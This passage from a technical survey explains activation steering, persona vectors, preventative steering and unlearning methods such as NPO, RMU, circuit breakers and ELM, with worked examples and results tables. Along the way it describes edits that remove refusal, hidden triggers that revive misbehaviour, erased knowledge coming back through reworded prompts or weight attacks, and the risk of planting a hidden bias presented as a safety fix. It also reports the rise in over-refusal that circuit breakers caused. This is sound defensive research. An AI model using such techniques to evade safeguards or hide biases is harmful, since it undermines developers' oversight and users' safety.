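Subtraction moves the flattering answer exactly to the honest average, but it pushes the other two further from flattery than any honest answer in the data, where later layers may produce hostility or nonsense. Projection sets all three answers to zero, so it cannot overshoot zero, but zero is not the honest average. Projection also erases the difference between congratulating someone on a correct proof and bluntly pointing out a mistake. The cap changes only the answer that was out of range.

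A projection can also be built into the weights permanently. A layer adds a vector *Wz* to the running activation, where *W* is a weight matrix and *z* an internal vector. Projecting *d* out of *Wz* gives *Wz* − *dd*ᵀ*Wz* = (*W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*)*z*, so replacing *W* by *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W* has the same effect with no extra computation when the network runs. Subtracting only a fraction of *dd*ᵀ*W* weakens the behaviour without removing it. A fixed offset does not depend on *z*, so no change to *W* can reproduce it.

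Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared three steering methods. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own past mistakes from users, then steered it toward honesty. One method shifted every token by a fixed amount. The other two moved only the tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary that a classifier had learned. All three methods raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100 and kept the text coherent. The fixed shift lowered scores on all three capability tests, while the selective methods mostly did less harm. However, one selective method, which moves every token on the dishonest side to the same target value, also reduced some of Llama's capability when used with the honesty vector, because ordinary benchmark text lay near the boundary or on the dishonest side of it.

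### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the search for directions behind character traits, which they called persona vectors. The traits included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (stating invented facts). Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the pipeline for their own experiments in *Inoculation Adapters*. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message), with one prompt in each pair to elicit the trait and the other to elicit its opposite. The target model answers each of 50 questions ten times under each prompt, and another model scores the answers from 0 to 100. The pipeline keeps a pair of answers only if both are coherent and the trait scores at least 50 under the first prompt and less than 50 under the second. The persona vector is the difference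 between the target model's average activations on the two kinds of answer.

The simplest way to use the vector is to subtract it whenever the model runs. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this for both traits on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. Trait scores fell from between 4% and 34% to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except when Llama was steered against hallucination, where it dropped to 40% at the highest steering strength.

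Those models showed little of either trait to begin with. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) set a harder task by first making a model hallucinate more. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each in 20 wordings. Its accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. A plausible explanation, which they give, is that nothing in the model's earlier training supports either new true facts or invented ones, so practice at stating new facts can make it more likely to state invented ones.

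Subtracting the hallucination vector at run time reduced hallucination to its original level, about 20 out of 100. But the model also lost most of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach it, with accuracy on the new facts falling to 37%, and its MMLU scores fell substantially.

### Adding the trait during training

In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, instead of subtracting it after training, and stops adding it when training ends. In the two-number example, suppose fitting the new data requires a first coordinate of 3 and the model currently produces 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produce 3. If the developer adds (2, 0) during training, the first coordinate is already 3, so little error remains for training to correct along that direction. Without the vector, the finished model produces something close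 to 1 again.

On the new facts, Chen and Arditi found that preventative steering also returned hallucination to its original level, while accuracy stayed at 79%, with little loss on MMLU. The remaining loss of 14 points was far smaller than the 56 points lost at run time. They also tried the method on harmless medical data that did not induce the traits. MMLU hardly changed, and both sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual low levels to about zero.

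Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks the trait instead of supplying it. It compares activations before and after an initial round of fine-tuning and extracts the main directions of change. A person or another model then reads texts that strongly activate each direction and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept. Fine-tuning starts again with these directions projected out. In the example, the first coordinate is now always 0, so changing the weights along it cannot improve the fit. After training, the developer removes the projection. But the model can still learn the trait through directions that nobody picked out.

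Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering with CAFT in nine set-ups whose training data combined a trait worth learning with one to avoid, such as answering in French and giving reckless sports advice. On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off between learning the good trait and avoiding the bad one. However, the uncertainty is wide, and their version of CAFT took its directions from a different source than the original. In general, the methods that suppressed more of the bad trait also lost more of the good one.

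### What else the vector changes

An unchanged MMLU score is no evidence that a model's other behaviours are unchanged. In particular, trained refusal can depend on a few directions, so an edit can erase a safeguard as well as a fault.

In November 2026, Tang and colleagues published an audit of how preventative steering affects refusal. They fine-tuned their three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with the persona vector added at increasing strengths. The table gives results at the highest strength. Its last two columns show how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, after training without the vector and with it.

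| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% | 6% |

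The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96%. Coherence held steady in the same runs and MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points, so these usual checks would not have shown the change in refusal.

This side effect was welcome, but it may come mostly from the vector preventing some of the damage done by fine-tuning. The compliance rates without steering show that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had badly damaged refusal. For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave different results. Qwen2.5-14B's HarmBench score didn't change, while its compliance with unsafe prompts on a second test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the large differences for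 hallucination appeared in all three models.

The audit by Tang and colleagues also found much weaker suppression of the traits than Chen and Arditi did. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Also, training on data written to display a trait probably strengthens that trait more than training on a list of new facts does.

### Borrowed directions

Persona vectors for sycophancy are built from examples of sycophancy, and Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested in *Playing Devil's Advocate* whether such examples are necessary. They used vectors from a library that Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had built for *The Assistant Axis* by having models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recording the average activation for each. Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B toward three critical roles: sceptic, judge and devil's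 advocate. For comparison, they built a vector specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

The test had 300 philosophy questions. Each stated the user's opinion and offered two answers, one of which agreed with it. Kelkar and colleagues measured the log probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other. On average, the borrowed vectors reduced this gap 68% as much as the dedicated vector did on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen.

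Comparison with random vectors, a control that many steering experiments lack, makes the Gemma result more convincing than the Qwen result. Ten random vectors of the same size barely moved Gemma's score, and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, by very different amounts, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The dedicated vector had the same problem. Part of the 98% may therefore come from disturbing Qwen's activations in any direction.

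The sceptic vector did not remove the behaviour from Gemma. It lowered the rate of agreement by 9.6 points, from 59.7% to about 50%, which is also what a model choosing at random would score. Steering could also make a model disagree with everything. To check this, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims, and it still got all 16 right under the sceptic and judge vectors, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

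A role's name was a poor predictor of its effect on sycophancy. Steering toward agreeable roles such as peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. The directions for two other critical roles, scientist and contrarian, reduced it when added in Gemma but when subtracted in Qwen.

### Is the direction the behaviour?

The borrowed vectors were nearly at right angles to the dedicated one, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. If sycophancy were represented only by the dedicated direction, steering with the borrowed vectors should have had very little effect.

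Edits along orthogonal directions can interact because later layers combine the directions. Suppose a later layer computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4) from the two-number activation. At (3, 2) the output is 1, and it rises and falls with *x*₂. Subtracting 2 from *x*₁ makes the output 0, and small changes to *x*₂ then have no effect, even though the two coordinates are orthogonal. Two orthogonal pushes can also cause the same change in behaviour, because a later layer adds them together.

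*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of interaction in real models. Intervening on either of two orthogonal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. The paper therefore proposes a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction leaves the strength of the other unchanged throughout the network. Checking this condition requires experiments on the running model, not just the single dot product needed to check orthogonality.

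Steering became much less effective when *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) forced the directions for five personality traits to be orthogonal. The paper suggests that the traits rely on shared structure that the model needs to write coherently, and it ended up separating only the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Steering can still work when directions overlap. Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered a model to be more nervous with a vector that had a similarity of 0.6 to the one for carelessness. Carelessness changed as well, but less than nervousness did. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to reduce the overlap itself by learning features that are almost orthogonal to one another, and they use the amount of overlap between features to bound how far interference spreads.

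Some vectors affect a broader behaviour than their names suggest. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent, and all five mainly made it act more on its own and consult the user less. The vector for persistence shifted autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. Subtracting it to make an agent less persistent would therefore mostly make the agent less autonomous.

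Other directions capture only part of a behaviour. Toxic text about women and toxic text about immigrants may differ from harmless text along somewhat different directions, so a vector fitted to one kind may miss the other. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) splits each concept into a direction shared by all contexts and an orthogonal correction for each context. The shared direction generalised to contexts absent from training. Where the context was known, adding its correction could make steering more effective, so the corrections contained some of the concept.

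A behaviour that is easy to detect in a network's activations is not necessarily easy to steer. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two sets of activations were and how well steering worked. The personality directions in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) were useful for detecting traits, but their steering effect depended heavily on context, and an explicit personality in the prompt consistently overrode them.

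This evidence suggests that the direction is a way to control the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Steering or ablating it changes what the model does under the tested conditions, but the mechanism that produces the behaviour can remain, and the model can produce the behaviour in other ways.

### Long conversations and further training

Researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single chat questions, as Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled*, although developers increasingly deploy the same models as agents that use tools over many steps. The few tests on longer conversations give mixed results. *DIAL* (2026) trains a model to express a concept at an adjustable strength. The effect weakened over ten turns, and the overall score was 0.75 by the last. A version trained on longer contexts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Herbster and colleagues found that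 steering maintained honesty for five turns and compassion for ten. But the fixed shift made the model increasingly repetitive and, in the compassion conversations, less coherent. The selective methods largely avoided both problems.

Models can also drift without steering. Lu and colleagues found that their 275 roles differed most in how closely each resembled the model's default assistant character. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or with users who pressed the model about its own nature, moved activations away from that character and made harmful answers more likely. To stop this, Lu and colleagues used capping, but kept the assistant component above a minimum instead of below a maximum. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60%, with no loss on four capability tests. It also prevented harmful replies when they replayed conversations that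 had gone wrong, although the replays reused the original user's messages, and a real user would have reacted to the new answers.

Fine-tuning is a harder test for an edit that is already in the weights. Glass and colleagues built two edits into five models, one that shortened answers and one that suppressed refusal, then trained the models further on ordinary data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average. About one in a thousand of the training examples showed a refusal, which was apparently enough to cause this loss. The data rarely contradicted the edit for shorter answers, and that edit lasted better on average, though one model's answers returned fully to their old length. After reinforcement learning on different data, both edits kept nearly all their effect.

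Fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights in every run, even where the behaviour had mostly returned, so the models must have produced the old behaviour in some way other than by undoing the edit. Glass and colleagues did not identify how. They suspect, but did not test, that steering along the original direction would no longer work on the recovered behaviour. If a developer finds the edit intact in the weights, that is not evidence that it still works.

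A vector applied at run time may be more robust to fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues steered a Llama model that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. An honesty vector taken from the model before this fine-tuning still raised the score to between 75% and 79%. However, the fine-tuning had not rewarded the model for resisting steering.

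A trait can also survive in situations that standard tests do not cover. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three other ways of preventing bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning. One of them, inoculation prompting, resembles preventative steering but replaces the vector with a prompt that asks for the trait. With all three, models that looked repaired misbehaved again when the prompt contained certain triggers. Riché and colleagues found that even an instruction *not* to be malicious could act as a trigger after inoculation prompting. They argue that supplying the trait through removable weights leaves no prompt to become a trigger, and they found far fewer triggers when they tried it. The same argument should apply to a preventative vector, but Tang and colleagues did not search for triggers in their audit.

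## How do unlearning methods change the weights?

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the trained model on a loss with two terms:

*L* = *L*_forget + α·*L*_retain.

The forget term is low when the model does badly on the forget set, though methods define "badly" differently. The retain term is low when the model processes the retain set as it did before, and α sets how much this term counts toward the loss. Some forget terms depend on the model's output probabilities, others on activations in its middle layers. In both cases, fine-tuning can make any change to the weights that lowers the loss.

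### Making the right answer less likely

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set instead. Gradient difference, which *TOFU* (2024) credits to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, does the same while also training normally on the retain set:

*L* = E_forget[log *p*(*y*|*x*)] − E_retain[log *p*(*y*|*x*)].

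The first term falls as the correct continuation *y* of a forget-set text *x* becomes less likely, and the second falls as correct continuations on the retain set become more likely.

The first term has no minimum, because log *p* goes to minus infinity as *p* goes to zero. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so in ordinary training it vanishes as the model learns the token, but in gradient ascent it is strongest when *p* is near zero and the token is already forgotten. Training then keeps moving weights that the rest of the model depends on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In one of their tests, forgetting was best after six steps and then got drastically worse, with or without a retain term. According to Shankar and colleagues, gradient ascent takes a new path instead of retracing the one by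 which the model learned the data, and it leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget-set answer as rejected and does without a preferred one:

*L*_forget = (2/β)·E[log(1 + (π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*))^β)].

Here π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ its probability under the original model, and β a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

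*w* = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β).

At the start π equals π₀, so *w* is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With β = 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely has a *w* of about 0.02, so training barely changes it further. A smaller β weakens this slowdown, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic model, the distance of the weights from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

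Researchers tested NPO on the TOFU benchmark, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a model on all of them, make it unlearn some, and test statistically whether its answers differ from those of a model trained only on the rest. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed this test while keeping most of the model's general ability. Its answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but wrong. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten authors tended to give that answer to common-sense questions too.

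The retain term also improved forgetting, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 brought the unlearned model closer to the retrained one on the forget set, but raising it above 2 moved the model away again. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The result would resemble a retrained model, which would also answer in the right form with the wrong facts.

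### One training step of RMU

RMU does not use the model's answers at all. It picks a layer ℓ and a random vector *u* of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. Let *h* be the activation at layer ℓ in the model being trained and *h*₀ the activation in a frozen copy of the original. In the form given by Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, the loss is

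*L* = E_forget‖*h* − *cu*‖² + α·E_retain‖*h* − *h*₀‖².

The first term pulls every forget-set activation toward the same meaningless point, *cu*. The second holds retain-set activations where they were.

Suppose the forget sentence is "The lighthouse at Port Ansel is green" and the retain sentence is "Copper conducts heat well". To keep the arithmetic short, we use one token from each and activations with only two numbers. Let *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so the target is (6, 8).

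1. Both copies of the model process both sentences as far as layer ℓ. They are still identical, so both give (3, 1) for the lighthouse and (2, −1) for copper.
2. The forget term is (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 58. The retain term is 0.
3. The optimiser works out which small weight changes would lower the total and makes them. The lighthouse activation moves to (3.3, 1.7). Copper passes through the same weights, so it moves as well, to (2.1, −0.8).
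4. At the next step the forget term is about 47. The retain term is now 0.05, and with α = 100 it adds 5 to the loss, so the gradient also pulls copper back toward (2, −1).

After many such steps, the edited layers move the representation of text about the lighthouse to (6, 8) and leave that of text about copper almost unchanged. They can do this only by responding differently to the two topics, so RMU in effect trains them to detect the lighthouse topic and shift its representation by a large amount.

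Li and colleagues found that updating only layer ℓ and the two layers before it was enough, which saved enough memory for them to run unlearning on a 34-billion-parameter model. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the updated layers and *c* separately to control how widely the edit spreads. With Li and colleagues' choice, the layers after ℓ all keep their original weights, but they now receive almost the same vector for every forget-set token, so their output hardly depends on the text. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the next-token scores close to random and leaves the model with low confidence in any token, which would explain why RMU models often answer forget-set questions with nonsense.

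They also found that RMU training fails to converge when the activations are longer than *c*. Activations grow longer through the network, so a value of *c* that works in early layers fails in later ones. Their fix, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the length of each original activation.

A later paper, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, links RMU to NPO. Suppose *v* is a small random push with mean zero and variance μ in every coordinate. Then

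E[loss(*h* + *v*)] ≈ loss(*h*) + (μ/2)·tr(*H*),

where tr(*H*), the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around *h*. If it does curve upward, a random push raises the loss on the forget set on average, which is also what NPO does. The approximation needs small pushes in varying directions, though, and RMU makes a large push in one direction. The result is better read as an analogy than as a proof that the methods are equivalent.

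### Turning harmful activations at right angles

Zou, a co-author of the RMU paper, and others developed a related method against harmful behaviour in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call it representation rerouting, and the edited models are said to have circuit breakers. The loss on harmful text is

*L*_forget = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)).

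The cosine is 1 at the start, when the new activation points the same way as the old one. It is 0 once the two are at right angles, and the maximum stops training from pushing it below 0. The lighthouse activation (3, 1) could move to (−1, 3) or any other vector at a right angle to it. The retain term is again the distance between the new and original activations. At first all the weight is on the forget term, but weight shifts steadily to the retain term until the two count equally at the end.

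This loss has no target length to tune. When Zou and colleagues instead tried pulling activations toward a fixed random unit vector, training failed to converge. The findings on Adaptive RMU suggest a reason, which is that activations in the layers Zou and colleagues edited (10 and 20) are probably much longer than 1.

The forget data are harmful answers, rather than documents on a topic as in RMU. For a model that already refuses harmful requests, Zou and colleagues deleted the request and kept only the answer. With the request included, the model's activations would mostly represent a refusal, and training would break the refusal. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set to prevent this. The edit barely changed the capability scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the model's refusal rate in a sample of ordinary user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

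### Training toward a novice's answers

NPO lowers a probability without specifying what should replace it, and RMU replaces an activation with noise. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, instead train the model toward a definite output, namely what it would write if it didn't have the knowledge. No such model exists, so their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), estimates its output from the original model. It runs that model three times on each forget-set text: once as it is, once after a prefix describing the writer as a novice in the subject, and once after a prefix describing an expert. The target for the next token *t* is

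*P*_target(*t*) ∝ *P*(*t*)·(*P*(*t* | novice)/*P*(*t* | expert))^η.

Suppose the original model gives "green" a probability of 0.8 and "white" 0.2. These become 0.4 and 0.6 after the novice prefix, and 0.9 and 0.1 after the expert prefix. With η = 1, "green" gets 0.8 × 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.36 and "white" gets 0.2 × 0.6/0.1 = 1.2, which rescale to 0.23 and 0.77 so that they add up to 1. With η = 2, "green" falls to 0.02. If the model gave the same probabilities after both prefixes, both ratios would be 1 and ELM would erase nothing, so the method depends on how well the model can imitate a novice.

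ELM minimises the cross-entropy between the edited model's output and this target. On the retain set, the target is the original model's output. For small models, a third term helps with fluency by training the model on whole passages generated from the target distribution. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters produced fluent text without it. The edit consists of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weight matrices. ELM places them in early layers because earlier research had located factual recall in the early and middle layers.

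Gandikota and colleagues removed one term at a time on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model:

| Loss | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Full ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Without the forget term | 64.8% | 58.0% | 2.7 |
| Without the retain term | 24.3% | 23.6% | 22.0 |
| Without the fluency term | 27.6% | 55.7% | 29.8 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the answers to forget-set questions are under a second language model, so gibberish scores high. Without the retain term, ELM produced the lowest biology score in the table, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A low forget score is therefore weak evidence of selective erasure unless scores for the retained abilities are reported with it.

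RMU had a perplexity of 24.8 in the same comparison. Both methods produced unusual activations in the early layers, but ELM's returned to normal lengths by the middle of the network and RMU's never did. Gandikota and colleagues suspect this is why text from models edited with RMU is less fluent.

### Erasing toxicity from pairs

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one toxic and one harmless, because toxic language is a tendency rather than a topic. Preference training normally uses such pairs to make one continuation more likely than the other. The paper's method, REPO, instead uses them to remove the difference between the model's activations on the two continuations.

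REPO attaches a small neural network, the discriminator, to the model's last block. At every token the discriminator guesses whether the text is toxic or harmless. The discriminator learns to reduce its error *L*_disc, while the language model learns to increase it:

*L* = α·*L*_retain − (1 − α)·*L*_disc.

The retain term compares the language model's next-token probabilities on harmless text with the original model's. Without it, training could make the discriminator useless by giving every token the same activation. The model's last step computes token scores as a linear function of the activation *h*, *Wh* + *b*, so if a toxic continuation led to exactly the same activations as its harmless partner, the model would have to continue both in the same way.

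An automated rater gave GPT-2 small's continuations an average toxicity score of 0.096 after REPO, 0.139 after NPO and 0.153 after RMU. The researchers also report that REPO holds up better under further fine-tuning. The largest model they tested has 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

REPO is the only method here whose loss directly penalises readable information, so it comes closest to the concept erasure described earlier. Like other adversarial erasers, it does not guarantee that a newly trained discriminator would fail to recover that information.

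### What the losses leave in the weights

A network can minimize any of these losses on the forget set and still hold the fact. The table shows one way this can happen for each method, using the lighthouse as the example fact.

| Method | The forget term is lowest when | The weights could achieve this by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, NPO | "green" has probability 0 | identifying "green" as the answer and suppressing it at the end |
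| RMU | every forget-set activation at layer ℓ is *cu* | detecting the topic and overwriting the activation |
| Representation rerouting | new and old activations are at right angles | rotating every harmful activation by 90 degrees |
| ELM | next-token probabilities match the novice target | changing "green" to "white" in the last layers |
| REPO | the discriminator cannot separate the two kinds of text | cancelling the difference just before the discriminator |

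Gradient difference and NPO even reward the network for continuing to use the fact. Someone who has never heard of Port Ansel might put the probability that its lighthouse is green at 10%. The network must still connect this lighthouse with green to hold the probability of "green" at zero while other colours stay plausible.

Representation rerouting can make the cosine between the original and new activations zero without removing any information. If it rotates every activation (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*), the cosine is always zero, but rotating back recovers the original exactly. RMU constrains activations more tightly. If every forget-set token had exactly the activation *cu*, nobody could read anything about the lighthouse at layer ℓ, but the untouched weights after layer ℓ could still hold the fact.

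These solutions show what the losses permit, and training may find others. For example, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that REPO changed neurons associated with toxicity deep in the network. But none of the losses favours removing the fact over hiding it, because they are all computed from outputs and activations on particular texts, and a fact that is stored but disconnected affects neither.

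### How much else the model loses

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same data for each. For each method, they saved eight versions of the model and reported the one that best balanced forgetting with general ability. They used MT-Bench to rate long written answers out of 10.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 70% | 64% | 7.8 |
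| Gradient difference | 25% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 61% | 7.6 |

All four methods reduced accuracy on the biology test to chance, but attacks on the weights or activations brought it back to at least 57% in every case. The methods differed in what they damaged. The model unlearned with gradient difference kept most of its MMLU score but almost lost the ability to write, which a multiple-choice test cannot detect.

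Such rankings depend heavily on tuning. Gandikota and colleagues also applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but lowered its WMDP-Bio score only to 46%, with an MMLU score of 57%. Che and colleagues' version of RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score much further and did slightly less damage to general performance. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than the older ones they compare it with, so a third party's comparison deserves more trust, although Gandikota is also one of Che's co-authors.

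### Side behaviours of misdirection

RMU's target is supposed to be a meaningless vector with an arbitrary direction, but the usual recipe draws each coordinate of *u* between 0 and 1, so any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, drawing a new vector at every training step worked when the coordinates were all positive but failed when they were centred on zero, probably because positive vectors point in similar directions, while centred ones cancel out over many steps.

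In November 2026, *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues) replaced the random vector with a meaningful one, a concept direction *d* taken from a linear probe. Its forget term pulls each activation toward *h*₀ + *cd*, which amounts to training a steering vector into the weights for forget-set text. The forget set was still text about biology and cyberattacks, and the retain set was still Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

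Unlearning with a direction for truthfulness lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP questions from 54% to 28%, nearly as much as unlearning with a random vector. It also raised the model's score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 55% to 62%, compared with 56% for a random vector. Removing the truthfulness component from forget-set activations, instead of adding to it, lowered the TruthfulQA score to 40%.

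Unlearning toward a vector that points from negative to positive sentiment did more harm. The original model correctly labelled 83% of negative passages in a standard sentiment test. This fell to 77% after unlearning toward a random vector and to 44% after unlearning toward the sentiment vector. MMLU accuracy was 56% with the random vector and 55% with the sentiment vector, so a developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

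None of the sentiment passages came from the forget set, so the retain term had not confined the push to hazardous topics. Dang and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this effect by choosing a target that makes the unlearned model more truthful or more likely to refuse. They also warn that someone could misuse it to give a model a hidden bias while presenting the change as a safety measure.

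### Why nearby retain data matter most

A retain term protects only text that resembles the retain set. "Copper conducts heat well" is unlike the lighthouse sentence, so a small penalty is enough to keep its activation in place. "The ferry at Port Ansel is called the *Marigold*" mentions the same town as the lighthouse sentence, and its activation probably lies close to those that RMU pushes away. If the retain set contains nothing about Port Ansel, the loss does not change when RMU pushes the ferry sentence's activation away too.

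Li and colleagues blame this for the sharp drops in their model's virology and computer security scores. Their retain set was Wikitext, which doesn't show where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. They had also collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but unlearning was less effective with them, apparently because training on those texts restored the knowledge being removed. The texts that would best mark the boundary are also the most likely to contain the hazardous knowledge or help the model relearn it. ELM also lowers performance on neighbouring subjects, but somewhat less than RMU does.

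*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to pushing every feature of an activation, whether or not it relates to the hazardous topic, and proposes pushing only selected features. For companies that keep their weights private, Li and colleagues suggest giving the public access to the unlearned model and giving vetted virologists and security researchers access to the original.

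Unlearning can also damage a model's answers to questions unrelated to the forgotten topic. Dang and colleagues (2025) show that a single word from the forget set, included by accident in an otherwise harmless question, can make an unlearned model misbehave. They compare this to a backdoor, in which a saboteur trains a model to malfunction whenever a trigger word appears. Unlearning has a similar effect by accident, because it teaches the model to connect forget-set words with a disrupted activation, and the retain set rarely contains those words in harmless contexts.

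Their remedy, random noise augmentation, adds a little noise to retain-set activations during training while still requiring the usual output. This makes the model less sensitive to small shifts in its activations, including those caused by a stray forget-set word. They report that the method makes unlearned models considerably more reliable on such questions without weakening the forgetting. The method also needs no text on subjects close to the forget topic, so it avoids reteaching what the model is supposed to lose.

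## Does erased knowledge stay hidden when the question is reworded?

An unlearning loss measures forgetting only on the texts in the forget set. If those texts are all plain English questions about the lighthouse at Port Ansel, the network can learn to disrupt its answers to that kind of question. An attacker who can only type prompts may then avoid the disruption by asking in a different form.

For example, suppose the first number in an activation, *a*, measures how closely the text resembles the forget set, and the second identifies the lighthouse. Suppose also that the edited layers disrupt the computation in proportion to max(0, *a* − 2). A plain question produces the activation (3, 1), so the edited layers disrupt the computation. The same question inside a sailor's letter produces (1.5, 1). Because 1.5 is below 2, there is no disruption, and later layers use the second number to retrieve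 "green" as before.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. Where the erasure generalised well, it seemed to work like a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity.

Rewording a question can also raise the score for more ordinary reasons. It may get a usable answer from a model that had been producing gibberish, or it may give away part of the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that unlearning tests often give away information like this, which makes it hard to tell what the model already knew.

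### An attacker that adapts

The common benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, use prompts fixed in advance. Shankar and colleagues object that someone who knows the unlearning method can search for wording that brings the knowledge back. On 30 November 2026, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* announced a test, run jointly with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, that includes such an attacker.

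In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about all 200 invented authors in TOFU, then applied six unlearning methods to copies of the model, with 2, 10 or 20 authors to forget. Four methods change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two leave the weights unchanged. SPUL puts a few learned vectors in front of the prompt, and ICUL adds worked examples that include a wrong answer to the question being asked.

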